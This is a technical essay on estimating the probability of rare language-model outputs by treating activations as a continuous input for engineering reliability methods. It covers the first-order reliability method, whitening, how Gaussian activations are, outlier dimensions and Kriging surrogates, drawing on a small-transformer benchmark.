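# Using a language model's activations as a continuous input space for structural reliability methods

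## What do reliability methods need, and why try activations instead of text?

Structural reliability analysis estimates how likely a structure is to fail, for instance how likely a slope is to slide or a ship to sink. Well-designed structures rarely fail, so engineers have spent decades developing methods to compute small failure probabilities without waiting for failures to occur by chance. Developers of language models have a similar problem. A model may produce harmful or absurd output on a tiny fraction of its inputs, and they want to know how large that fraction is. The engineering methods can't be applied directly to text because they need quantities that vary continuously, such as wind speed or soil strength, and text is a string of discrete symbols. But the model converts text into vectors of real numbers, called activations, and the idea is to use these as the input to the reliability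 methods instead.

### The probability of a rare output

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the sequence. In the simplest mode of use the model outputs whichever token has the highest logit, so a given input always yields the same output. Now fix a distribution D from which the inputs come, and pick one token t, the target token. The task is to estimate

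p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D,

where M(x) is the top-scoring token on input x. All the randomness is in the input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem in this form under the name low probability estimation. They care about such rare outputs because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it met in training, and because the inputs can shift, sometimes at an attacker's hand, until a rare one is no longer rare.

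The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N inputs, run the model on each and take the fraction of runs that output t. This estimate is right on average, and *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) derives its relative error as √((1 − p)/(Np)). Getting that error down to 10% takes a million runs for p = 10⁻⁴ and a hundred billion for p = 10⁻⁹. With only 65,536 runs, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion output even once is about 1 in 15,000, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, a zero looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

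### What engineers do instead

Engineers collect the uncertain quantities into a vector X. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (Agrell and Dahl, 2020) mentions dimensions, material properties, wind speed and wave height. A limit-state function g maps X to a number that is zero or negative exactly when the structure fails. The failure region is the set of inputs where g ≤ 0, and the failure probability is the integral of the density of X over that region (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*).

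Plain sampling is as unattractive here as it is for language models, because each evaluation of g may be a long simulation. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026) studied a soil slope whose strength varies randomly from place to place. A conventional finite-element run took a median of 73 seconds. They estimated that 10% accuracy at p = 10⁻³ would require about 100,000 runs, which would take roughly twelve weeks.

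Many reliability methods start with a change of coordinates. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) sets out the usual assumptions: the inputs have continuous distributions with a known joint density, and some transformation turns them into independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 without changing any probabilities. For independent inputs, the transformation is uᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of the i-th input and Φ is that of the standard Gaussian. Dependent inputs need the more elaborate Rosenblatt or Nataf transformation. In the new coordinates, called standard normal space, the density is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin and falls off quickly as that distance grows.

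That makes one failure point special. The design point u* is the point of the failure region nearest the origin, and hence the failure point with the highest density. Its distance from the origin, β = ‖u*‖, is the reliability index. The first-order reliability method replaces the curved boundary of the failure region by the flat plane that touches it at u*. The probability of landing beyond a flat plane at distance β is easy to work out, because only the coordinate perpendicular to the plane matters and that coordinate is a single standard Gaussian. So

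p ≈ Φ(−β).

A probability of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to β ≈ 4.26, and 10⁻⁹ to β ≈ 6.0, so a change of four orders of magnitude in probability moves the distance β by less than two units. This is convenient for the search, but it means that a small error in β produces a large relative error in p.

The formula is exact if the boundary is flat. Robjanghvad and Youwai fitted a linear approximation to their slope's limit-state function and found β = 3.21, which gives a failure probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. A million random draws from the same approximation gave 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, a difference due to sampling noise. Curvature makes the formula less accurate. A worked example in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) has β = 2.74 and a first-order estimate of 3.07 × 10⁻³, which is 7% higher than the 2.87 × 10⁻³ from ten million samples. The error can be much larger when the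 boundary bends sharply or there are several design points, a weakness that Jeon and colleagues also note.

Finding u* requires a gradient. The standard search linearises g at the current point, moves to the point nearest the origin where the linearised g equals zero, and repeats until the point stops moving. Other reliability methods depend on the same geometry. A surrogate model is an approximation of g that is quick to compute, and fitting one from a few hundred runs works only if nearby inputs give similar values of g. Multilevel splitting, which is closely related to what engineers call subset simulation, passes through a series of increasingly rare intermediate events and multiplies their conditional probabilities. It moves from one level to the next by slightly perturbing existing samples. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failure is common, then reweights each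 sample by the ratio of its true density to its sampling density. In one case from the slope study, plain sampling produced a single failure in 1,000 runs. When Robjanghvad and Youwai moved the centre of the sampling distribution to an approximate design point, 128 of 300 runs failed, and they obtained p ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 15%.

### What text lacks

Token sequences are discrete, so a distribution over them gives each sequence a probability but no density. One could still generate each token from a Gaussian variable by cutting the real line into intervals and assigning a token to each, but the limit-state function would then be flat almost everywhere, with jumps at the cuts, and would have no slope to follow. Counting the positions at which two sequences differ gives a distance, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves, because swapping one token may barely change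 the logits or change them greatly. A limited kind of gradient is available if each token is represented as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, since one can differentiate the target logit with respect to that vector. Wu and Hilton use this gradient to make a linear estimate of the effect of replacing a token, in two importance-sampling estimators that search over text (ITGIS and MHIS). However, a small step along the gradient leads to something that is no longer a token, and a full replacement is a big step for a linear estimate. Earlier researchers had run multilevel splitting on the inputs of image classifiers, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, say that the discreteness of text makes it difficult to run directly on the inputs of language models.

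### Treating the activation as the random input

A transformer, the kind of network at issue here, computes in layers, each of which takes in activations and produces new ones. Suppose one cuts the network in two after its last layer. The first part, f, turns a token sequence x into an activation a = f(x), a vector of d real numbers at the final token position. The second part, h, turns that activation into logits. Since the logits are h(f(x)), the activation contains everything about the input that bears on which token wins. The limit-state function can then be

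g(a) = max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(a) − hₜ(a),

the largest competing logit minus the target logit. It stays positive as long as some other token is ahead and reaches zero when the target token draws level. (Exact ties are rare enough to ignore.) Parulekar and Liu work with the same margin with its sign reversed, so that larger values mean closer to the event.

The activation can be taken before or after the network's final LayerNorm, and this determines whether the map h from activations to logits is linear. LayerNorm rescales each activation to a standard mean and spread. The network then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token. Wu and Hilton take the activation after LayerNorm, so h(v) = vW_U is linear. The activations that give the target token a higher logit than one given competitor then form a half-space, and the failure region is the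 intersection of these half-spaces over all other tokens in the vocabulary, which is always convex. Parulekar and Liu take the activation before LayerNorm, so h(a) = LayerNorm(a)W_U is not linear, but their sampler can move freely without keeping to the shape that LayerNorm imposes on its outputs. "Pre-unembedding activation" can mean either vector, so each use should specify which.

The rewriting is exact up to this point, since the probability that g(f(x)) ≤ 0 is p when x comes from D. The cut gives a space where distances are defined, automatic differentiation gives the gradient of g, and a sampler can take arbitrarily small steps while running only h. But there is no formula for the density of the induced activation distribution, which is the distribution of a = f(x) when x comes from D, and one can sample from it only by running the model on text. Estimators therefore replace it with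 a fitted activation distribution, typically a Gaussian or something with heavier tails, and a probability under the fitted distribution may differ from the one under the induced distribution.

### Whitening

Raw activations are badly scaled. In the models that Parulekar and Liu examined, a few coordinates have variances orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so ordinary distance would mostly measure those few. Whitening removes the imbalance. One runs the model on a sample of inputs, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting activations v, finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and sets

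u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

The new vector u has mean zero, and its covariance is A⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀ, which is the identity matrix. Many choices of A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, but they differ only by a rotation of u, which doesn't change its length, so ‖u‖² = (v − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ) for all of them. A search for the nearest failure point can therefore minimise ‖u‖, the distance from the origin. Wu and Hilton add a small multiple of the identity to Σ before factorising it, which keeps A invertible.

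Whitened activations have zero mean and identity covariance, as in standard normal space, but they are standard normal only if the original activations are jointly Gaussian. Only in that case does Φ(−β) keep the meaning that engineers give it. Whitening is the many-dimensional version of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which Zuev lists as sufficient only for Gaussian inputs. It makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which is weaker than making them independent. For example, if z is a standard Gaussian, then z and z² − 1 have zero correlation even though the first determines the second completely.

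### The benchmark

Most of the measurements of how well any of this works come from one benchmark, which Wu and Hilton built and Parulekar and Liu later reused. It has three small transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each has activations of width d = 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and each learned from web text and Python code. The inputs come from eight distributions of short sequences:

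| Name | Length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | hexadecimal characters, weighted as in long random strings |
| camel | 33 | capitalised word fragments, weighted as in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | capitals and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
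| spanish | 25 | tokens of letters and spaces, weighted as in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | a pattern of the type "A for …, R for …" with random words that fit the letters |

In all eight distributions, the token at each position is independent of the others, so the english inputs have English vocabulary but no grammar. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the last four only after the methods were final, to avoid tuning them to the test.

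They estimated the true probabilities by brute force, running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each combination of model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens from those with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used all of them. This gave 5,926 probabilities to estimate across the 24 combinations. The reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times in 2³² samples, which Parulekar and Liu calculate gives a relative standard error of about 48%. An estimate that differs from one of the rarest references by a factor of 1.5 may therefore be accurate, but noise in the reference is unlikely to explain errors of a factor of ten or more.

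Wu and Hilton gave each estimator roughly 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls. They chose a number below 10⁵ so that plain sampling would almost always return zero, though at the top of the range, a probability of 10⁻⁵, it would still find at least one hit about half the time. The square of this number exceeds 10⁹, which leaves room for an estimator that constructs n² artificial activations from n real ones. The budgets are only approximately equal, because MHIS uses 50% more calls to warm up its search and ITGIS needs backward passes as well as forward ones. Methods that work on stored activations can reuse the same 65,536 samples for every target token.

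Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite when q = 0, and several estimators often return zero, so Wu and Hilton first pass all outputs through a curve axᶜ + b, with a, b and c fitted to minimise the loss for each method and distribution. They score each token with a curve fitted to the others. Parulekar and Liu object that the fit needs the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which nobody would have in a real application. The objection seems right, so the published losses describe estimators after a correction that a user could not make.

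The setting is artificial in other ways, as its designers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, acknowledge. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* calls the independence of the tokens a pretty restrictive choice. ARC made the tokens independent for the sake of the estimators that search over text, and notes that its activation-based estimators would run unchanged on any distribution that one can sample from. Single-token outputs are also unrealistic, because a developer could simply block a token they feared, and the behaviour that worries people involves long outputs or actions in the world. The models' small size is a more serious limitation, since they have at most four layers and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether the error patterns they found persist at modern scale.

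## How close to Gaussian are a language model's activations?

The formula p ≈ Φ(−β) applies to whitened activations only if they are Gaussian. Researchers who study activations for other reasons often describe them as roughly Gaussian, and some have published histograms that closely follow a bell curve. Most of that evidence is for a weaker property than a reliability estimate requires.

### Three meanings of "near-Gaussian"

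"Close to Gaussian" can mean that each coordinate of the activation has a bell-shaped histogram, that the coordinates are jointly Gaussian, so every weighted sum of them is Gaussian too, or that the far tails are Gaussian, so values five or six standard deviations from the mean are as rare as they would be under a Gaussian. An exactly joint Gaussian distribution has all three properties, but a distribution can be close to having one and far from having another.

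A design-point estimate needs the tail property to hold for one particular weighted sum, the whitened activation's coordinate in the direction of the design point. For the benchmark's probabilities, the relevant values lie between about 4.3 and 6 standard deviations.

Coordinates can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. Let z be a standard Gaussian and let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of z. Then z and sz are each exactly standard Gaussian, and they are uncorrelated, so whitening doesn't change them. Their sum divided by √2 also has variance 1, but it equals zero half the time and √2·z the other half. It exceeds 5 with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 350 times the probability for a standard Gaussian, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

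A histogram can also hide a bad tail in a single coordinate. Suppose a coordinate is standard Gaussian on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3 on the other. The difference would be invisible in a plot, but the coordinate would land more than five standard deviations above its mean about 165 times as often as a Gaussian would. Excess kurtosis, the usual summary of tail weight, would barely change. It is the average fourth power of the standardised values, minus the Gaussian value of 3. Here it is 0.19, which most people would call near-Gaussian.

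### Inputs, coordinates or weights

Researchers build histograms of activations in different ways. In the estimation problem the network is fixed and the inputs vary, so the relevant histogram shows the activation's component along one direction over many inputs. Many studies instead plot a histogram of the coordinates of a single input's activation. Theorists often fix the input and study what happens when they redraw the network's random weights.

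The distribution of activations across inputs can be very different from the distribution of coordinates within a single vector. Suppose one coordinate is always close to 1,000, the others are always close to zero, and each fluctuates around its own mean as an independent Gaussian from input to input. The activations are then exactly jointly Gaussian across inputs, though every vector contains an enormous outlier. If a network instead returned the same 512 Gaussian-looking numbers for every input, the coordinates of each vector would pass any test for Gaussianity, but the activations would not vary across inputs.

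The theorems about infinitely wide networks concern random weights. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and if the weights are many and independent, the central limit theorem makes that sum nearly Gaussian over the draw of the weights. In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) extend this kind of result to networks during training. They study the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer block takes as input and then adds its output to. They find that as the network grows, with the data and the number of training steps fixed, the residual stream remains jointly Gaussian under both plain gradient descent (SGD) and Muon, a training algorithm that transforms the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

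Their argument rests on symmetry. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting all the weights to match does not change the network's outputs. Gaussian initial weights have no preferred direction, and neither SGD nor Muon introduces one, so the trained vectors are still equally likely to point in any direction. If the vectors' lengths and inner products converge to fixed values as the width grows, a few coordinates of such a vector are approximately independent Gaussians.

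The argument fails for Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. In Zhou and Bordelon's toy network, the first Adam step shifts every weight up or down by the same distance η, which turns a Gaussian population of weights into an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at η and −η. Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm also breaks the full rotational symmetry, as does any learned scale for each coordinate.

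Even where the theorem holds, it does not solve the estimation problem. It describes a coordinate's values on a fixed, finite list of inputs, where the randomness comes from the weights or, equivalently, from the choice of coordinate. In a trained network the weights are fixed, so each coordinate is a fixed function of the text, and its distribution depends on D. If D contained only two texts, every coordinate would take at most two values, however wide the network.

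### What histograms of trained models show

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy et al., 2024) plots activations from the language model Llama-3-8B as it reads web text. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. At layers 8, 16 and 24, the vectors entering these blocks have Gaussian-like histograms. The vectors inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The pre-unembedding activation is more comparable to the vectors entering the blocks, because both come from the residual stream.

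The choice between a Gaussian and a Laplace shape matters a great deal in the tail. A Laplace variable lies more than five standard deviations above its mean with probability 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,500 times the Gaussian figure. But Liu and colleagues judged the shapes by eye against fitted curves, and they note that some activations have heavy tails and outliers. They did not need more precision because their method, TEAL, speeds up a model by setting the smallest activations to zero, which depends on how many values lie near the centre.

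TEAL sets its threshold from the distribution pooled over all coordinates, and pooling can make the distribution look more or less Gaussian than the individual coordinates are. If every coordinate were Gaussian but some varied much more than others, the pooled distribution would have heavier tails than a Gaussian. It would be exactly Laplace if the variances followed an exponential distribution. So neither the Laplacian histograms nor the bell-shaped ones show whether any single coordinate is Gaussian.

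Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, took the finding further than the histograms support. They cite TEAL for the statement that hidden states "loosely follow a Gaussian distribution", show similar plots for layers 16 and 20 of Llama 3.1-8B, and then model the whole vector as jointly Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Their aim is to shrink the memory that a model keeps of earlier tokens. For each earlier token the model stores a vector called a key, and a later token attends to it in proportion to exp(qᵀk/√m), where k is the key, q is the later token's query vector and m is the length of both. Queries are linear functions of the hidden state, so under the assumption they are Gaussian as well, with some mean μ_q and covariance Σ_q, and the average of the exponential has a closed form:

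exp(μ_qᵀk/√m + kᵀΣ_q k/(2m)).

The method discards the keys with the lowest expected contribution. On Ruler, a test of retrieval from long texts, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 with half of its stored keys and values removed, against 95.3 with all of them. This is some evidence that the Gaussian model usefully describes weighted sums of coordinates, since the formula depends on the distribution of qᵀk. However, the method only has to rank the keys, so an error that inflated every key's score by the same factor would not affect which keys it discards. The same error in a probability estimate would make the estimate wrong by that factor.

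Zhou and Bordelon report the most detailed measurements. They trained a GPT-2-type model with 12 blocks and a residual stream of width 768, using Muon for every weight matrix. They recorded activations on eight texts at two token positions, standardised each vector separately, and computed its excess kurtosis across coordinates. The table gives medians for the first block, before training and at update 4,500 of 6,200.

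| First-block quantity | Before training | Update 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP values before the nonlinearity | 0.03 | 54.8 |
| MLP values after the nonlinearity | 3.1 | 138.1 |
| MLP block's output | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.01 | −0.12 |

The figure of 54.8 comes from 16 vectors, which individually ranged from 29 to 79. Over all 12 blocks, the median before the nonlinearity was 0.51, so the extreme values occur at particular depths. The same quantity was close to zero before training, so training produced these values. They also have little effect on the residual stream, where each coordinate receives a weighted sum of 3,072 MLP values. A near-Gaussian vector at one point in a network therefore doesn't imply that vectors one matrix multiplication away are also near-Gaussian.

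Zhou and Bordelon also checked two-dimensional joint distributions. They paired matching coordinates of vectors from different depths and drew the ellipse that would hold 95% of the points if the pairs were Gaussian. At the end of training, between 3.9% and 6.6% of the points fell outside the ellipse, close to the expected 5%.

These results provide little evidence about tails. The largest of 768 standard Gaussian values is typically a little over 3, so a single vector contains no information about what happens at 5. The kurtosis estimate is also imprecise. For 768 independent Gaussian values, its standard error is about 0.18, which is roughly the excess kurtosis of the mixture whose tail was wrong by a factor of 165. The results also come only from comparing coordinates within a vector, for a handful of inputs.

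### Outlier dimensions

Other models look very different by the same measure. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Researchers call these coordinates outlier dimensions and the most extreme individual values massive activations. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024) trained GPT-2 models of several sizes with Adam and measured kurtosis (without subtracting 3, the Gaussian value) across coordinates, averaged over layers. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average was 1,657 at the first token and 352 at later tokens. The later-token figure rose steadily with model size, from 78 at 60 million parameters. Estimators for the benchmark read the activation at the last token, so the first-token extremes do not affect them directly.

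Kaul and colleagues traced the outliers mainly to the optimiser. In 130-million-parameter models, the kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both rescale each weight's update, and between 3 and 5 with SGD. They then wrote OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them and rotates the result back. It reduced the kurtosis to 3.0, with almost the same prediction accuracy as Adam.

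That fits Zhou and Bordelon's symmetry argument, and so does another result from the same experiments. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored ordinary LayerNorm, which learns a separate scale for every coordinate, the kurtosis went back up to 188. The near-Gaussian residual stream in *Sliding Networks* came from a model that was trained with Muon and had no learned scales in its normalisation. Those choices may be why it was near-Gaussian, so we shouldn't expect the same of a typical model trained with Adam and LayerNorm.

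Outlier dimensions matter less for a reliability method than a kurtosis of 352 suggests. Kaul and colleagues analyse an idealised vector with one dominant coordinate and Gaussian values elsewhere. Its kurtosis is of the order of the number of coordinates, but a suitable rotation spreads the large value evenly over all of them and brings the kurtosis to 3. Rotation doesn't change the vector's length or its distances to other vectors, so the kurtosis reflects the choice of axes as much as the geometry. Kaul and colleagues also found that the outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the input. If a coordinate is large by a constant amount, that amount is part of the mean μ, which whitening subtracts.

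There is reason to expect some structure in the remaining part, which changes with the input. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B on questions paired with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. At layers 20 to 30, kurtosis and other measures of how unevenly the vector spreads over its coordinates were clearly higher when the model answered from the passage than when it answered from memory. So the shape of the vector can depend on what the model is doing. An input distribution that prompts several kinds of behaviour may therefore produce a mixture of differently shaped clouds of activations, and even if each cloud were Gaussian, the mixture generally would not be.

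### Measurements across inputs

Parulekar and Liu measured how activations vary across inputs in the benchmark's own models, at the layer where their sampler works. They computed the variance over inputs of each of the 512 coordinates of the pre-unembedding activation, taken before the final LayerNorm, and sorted the coordinates from most to least variable. In all three models, variance fell steeply across the sorted coordinates before whitening and much less steeply after it. They used activations held out from the whitening fit, so the result also shows that the estimated transformation carries over to new inputs.

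A variance profile doesn't show a distribution's shape, though. Whitening flattens the variances of any distribution whose variances are finite, including a Laplace distribution. Parulekar and Liu say that the plot supports whitening only as a rescaling, and that it doesn't establish independence or the joint fit of the heavy-tailed distribution they use. Their estimates on the hex distribution were often far too low when they fitted a Gaussian, which is indirect evidence that the true tails are heavier than Gaussian for at least some inputs.

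One could test the shape directly by projecting the stored activations onto a direction of interest and comparing the result with a Gaussian, but the sample is too small to cover the part of the tail that matters. Among 65,536 draws from a Gaussian, one expects about one value above 4.2 standard deviations, and the benchmark's most common target tokens correspond to 4.3. Everything the estimators have to predict therefore lies just beyond the range of the data they can collect, so a fitted distribution must extrapolate even if it matches the histogram well.

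### Why projections so often look Gaussian

Bell-shaped histograms are common in all kinds of high-dimensional data. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave a general explanation in 1984. If most vectors in a large, high-dimensional set have about the same length and most pairs are nearly perpendicular, then for most directions, the vectors' projections have a nearly Gaussian histogram.

The projection of a fixed vector x onto a random direction is a sum of many small contributions, one from each of its d coordinates, so it is close to Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/d. Vectors of equal length have projections with the same variance, and nearly perpendicular vectors have nearly independent projections. If a set of vectors has both properties, its projections onto one random direction behave like independent draws from one Gaussian, whatever other structure the set has. If the lengths differ, the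 result is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails.

The theorem covers most directions, but the directions that matter here are not typical. Consider vectors whose 512 coordinates are independent and equal to +1 or −1. They all have length √512, and nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. The projection onto a random direction looks Gaussian, but the projection onto a coordinate axis takes only two values. The sum of 16 coordinates divided by 4 is roughly bell-shaped with variance 1, but unlike a Gaussian variable, it can never exceed 4. In a language model, the direction that separates the target token from its competitors comes from the unembedding matrix. Training shaped that matrix together with the activations, so there is no reason to treat the direction as random.

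The theorem's sense of closeness is also too weak, because it only means that the cumulative distribution functions differ by a small absolute amount. A difference of 10⁻⁴ would not be visible in a histogram, but it would allow an event with a Gaussian probability of 10⁻⁹ to have a true probability of 10⁻⁴.

### Vectors on a sphere

LayerNorm gives each activation vector a mean of zero and an average squared coordinate of 1. Before any learned scaling, the vectors therefore lie on a sphere of radius √d, and a distribution confined to a sphere cannot be Gaussian. This applies to Wu and Hilton's post-LayerNorm activations but not to the activations Parulekar and Liu studied.

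For d = 512 the effect is small if the vectors are spread evenly. The length of a standard Gaussian vector in 512 dimensions averages about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so a Gaussian is already concentrated near the sphere. To compare the tails, suppose the vectors are uniform on the sphere and look at one coordinate x. The points with a given x form a smaller sphere of radius √(d − x²). Its size, together with a correction for the slope of the surface at that height, gives the density

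f(x) ∝ (1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2).

As d grows, this tends to the Gaussian exp(−x²/2). With d = 512 and x = 5, the normalised density is 0.785 of the Gaussian's, and the probability of exceeding 5 is about a quarter lower. At x = 6, where the Gaussian tail probability is 10⁻⁹, the sphere gives a little over half that. The zero-mean condition removes one dimension, which hardly changes these numbers. The error is less than a factor of two over the benchmark's whole range, which is small compared with the factors of hundreds in the earlier examples. It is also in the opposite direction to the hex results, because the sphere makes tails thinner.

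The calculation assumes that variance is spread evenly across coordinates, which would not hold if there were outlier dimensions. No coordinate of a vector on this sphere can exceed √512 ≈ 22.6. For a coordinate with mean zero and standard deviation 1, that limit is 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, but for one with standard deviation 4.5 it is only about five. Whitening rescales such a coordinate to unit variance, but the limit is still about five standard deviations from the mean, so a fitted Gaussian would assign probability to values that the network cannot produce.

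## Which layer should stand in for the input, and is a surrogate model needed after it?

The activation-based estimators tested on the benchmark all work at the end of the network, but one can cut a transformer after any layer and treat the activations there as the random input. The probability that g(f(x)) ≤ 0 is p wherever the cut falls, but the cut's position affects how many numbers the random input contains and how much computation remains. The table gives both for the benchmark's models, where d = 512 and an input has k = 21 to 34 tokens.

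| Cut | Numbers in the random input | Computation left |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | k × d = 10,752 to 17,408 | the whole network |
| After a middle block | k × d = 10,752 to 17,408 | later blocks, LayerNorm, unembedding |
| After the last attention block | d = 512 | one MLP block, LayerNorm, unembedding |
| After the last MLP block | d = 512 | LayerNorm, unembedding |
| After the logits | 1 (the margin) | none |

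### From the embedding to the logits

A transformer starts by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. At a given position this vector can take at most 48,262 values, one for each token in the vocabulary. The random input is therefore still a choice from a list and has the same drawbacks as text. The gradient with respect to the embedding isn't new, because multiplying it by the table of embeddings gives the one-hot gradient that ITGIS and MHIS already use.

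After the first attention block, the vector at a position depends on all the tokens up to that point, so it can take far more values than a token embedding can. The number of possible values is still finite, even at the last layer, because there are only finitely many sequences of a given length. But a continuous density can be a reasonable description of so many points, though not of a short list of embeddings.

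In the middle of the network, the vector at the final position is not enough. The next attention block computes its output there from the vectors at every position, so the random input has to include all k of them. (Vectors at opening positions with fixed tokens, such as the initial "if" in one of the distributions, never vary, which lowers the count slightly.)

Only attention blocks mix positions, so after the last one, the final position's vector alone determines the logits. Using that vector as the random input reduces the input from k × d numbers to d. Taking the vector after the last MLP block doesn't reduce it further, but leaves only a normalisation and a matrix product to compute. LayerNorm discards the vector's mean and overall length, so two of the 512 dimensions before it have almost no effect on which token gets the highest logit.

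The number of dimensions already matters for whitening, which needs an estimate of the covariance matrix. A sample of 65,536 inputs provides 128 samples per dimension at the end of the network, where there are 512 dimensions, but fewer than four in the middle, where an input of 34 tokens has 17,408 dimensions. If the true covariance were the identity and the activations were Gaussian, the sample variances along the principal directions would range from about 0.83 to 1.18 at the end and from 0.23 to 2.30 in the middle, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. Whitening with the estimate from the middle would stretch some directions to twice their proper length and shrink others by a third. Errors of this size matter because a factor of two in β can change a probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹.

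These considerations favour a late cut, and an even later one would treat the margin itself as the random input. The limit state would then be trivial, and the estimate would depend entirely on the distribution fitted to one number. Wu and Hilton tried this as a baseline called Gaussian Logit Difference, which estimates the margin's mean and standard deviation and computes a tail probability from a Gaussian-type formula with tuned constants. Averaged over the eight distributions, its Itakura–Saito loss was 2.36, 2.50 and 2.48 on the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models, barely better than the 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 from always guessing the best constant. QLD, which uses the whole 512-number vector, had a lower average loss on all three models. A cut can therefore come too late, because the margin alone contains too little information about how its tail arises.

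### Kriging

Cutting in the middle of the network leaves a substantial computation, and engineers who face an expensive limit-state function usually fit a surrogate model to it. The most common kind is Kriging, which is another name for Gaussian-process regression. Li, Geng and Chen (2023), in *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis*, describe the usual version. It treats the unknown g as a constant plus a random Gaussian function, whose values at two points x and x′ have correlation

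R(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ θᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Nearby points therefore have similar values. The parameters θᵢ, fitted to the data, determine how quickly the similarity fades along each coordinate. Given completed runs of g, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at any new point. At the points already run, μ equals the computed value and σ is zero.

The standard deviation helps decide where to run g next. AK-MCS, a popular method, draws a large pool of random inputs and calculates U = |μ|/σ for each. Under the surrogate's Gaussian prediction, the chance that μ has the wrong sign is Φ(−U), which is 2.3% at U = 2. The method runs the true g at the point with the smallest U, refits the surrogate and repeats. The new points gather near the limit state, mostly where earlier runs are sparse. The surrogate can stay inaccurate elsewhere, since the failure probability depends only on the sign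 of g.

Rare failures make this harder because a random pool must be very large to contain any. Li, Geng and Chen drop the pool and use an optimisation algorithm to look for informative points. In *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis*, Liu, Cao and Cheung (2020) spread their initial candidates evenly over a box that extends five standard deviations in each direction. With n random inputs, they start from 12 or (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 runs of g, whichever is larger.

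A more serious difficulty is the number of inputs. Moustapha and Sudret (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators*, say that Kriging degrades significantly beyond about 20 inputs, and that choosing the runs adaptively helps only up to about the same number. The reason may be that the correlation formula depends on the distance between points. The squared distance between two random points in n-dimensional standard normal space has mean 2n and standard deviation √(8n). For n = 5 this is 10 ± 6.3, so some pairs are much closer than others. For n = 512 it is 1,024 ± 64, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, and a new point has no close neighbours to base a prediction on. Kriging can still work if g depends on only a few directions, but it then has to identify them from the data.

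### Reducing the number of dimensions

One remedy is to approximate g with several Kriging models that each cover only a few of the variables, as *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* does (Li, Liao and Chen, 2025). This makes sense when each variable is a physical quantity, such as a load or a thickness, and only some of them interact. Whitened activations have no natural axes, because whitening fixes the coordinates only up to a rotation. A function that splits into a sum of simpler functions along one set of axes generally won't along another, and 512 coordinates already have 130,816 pairs that could interact.

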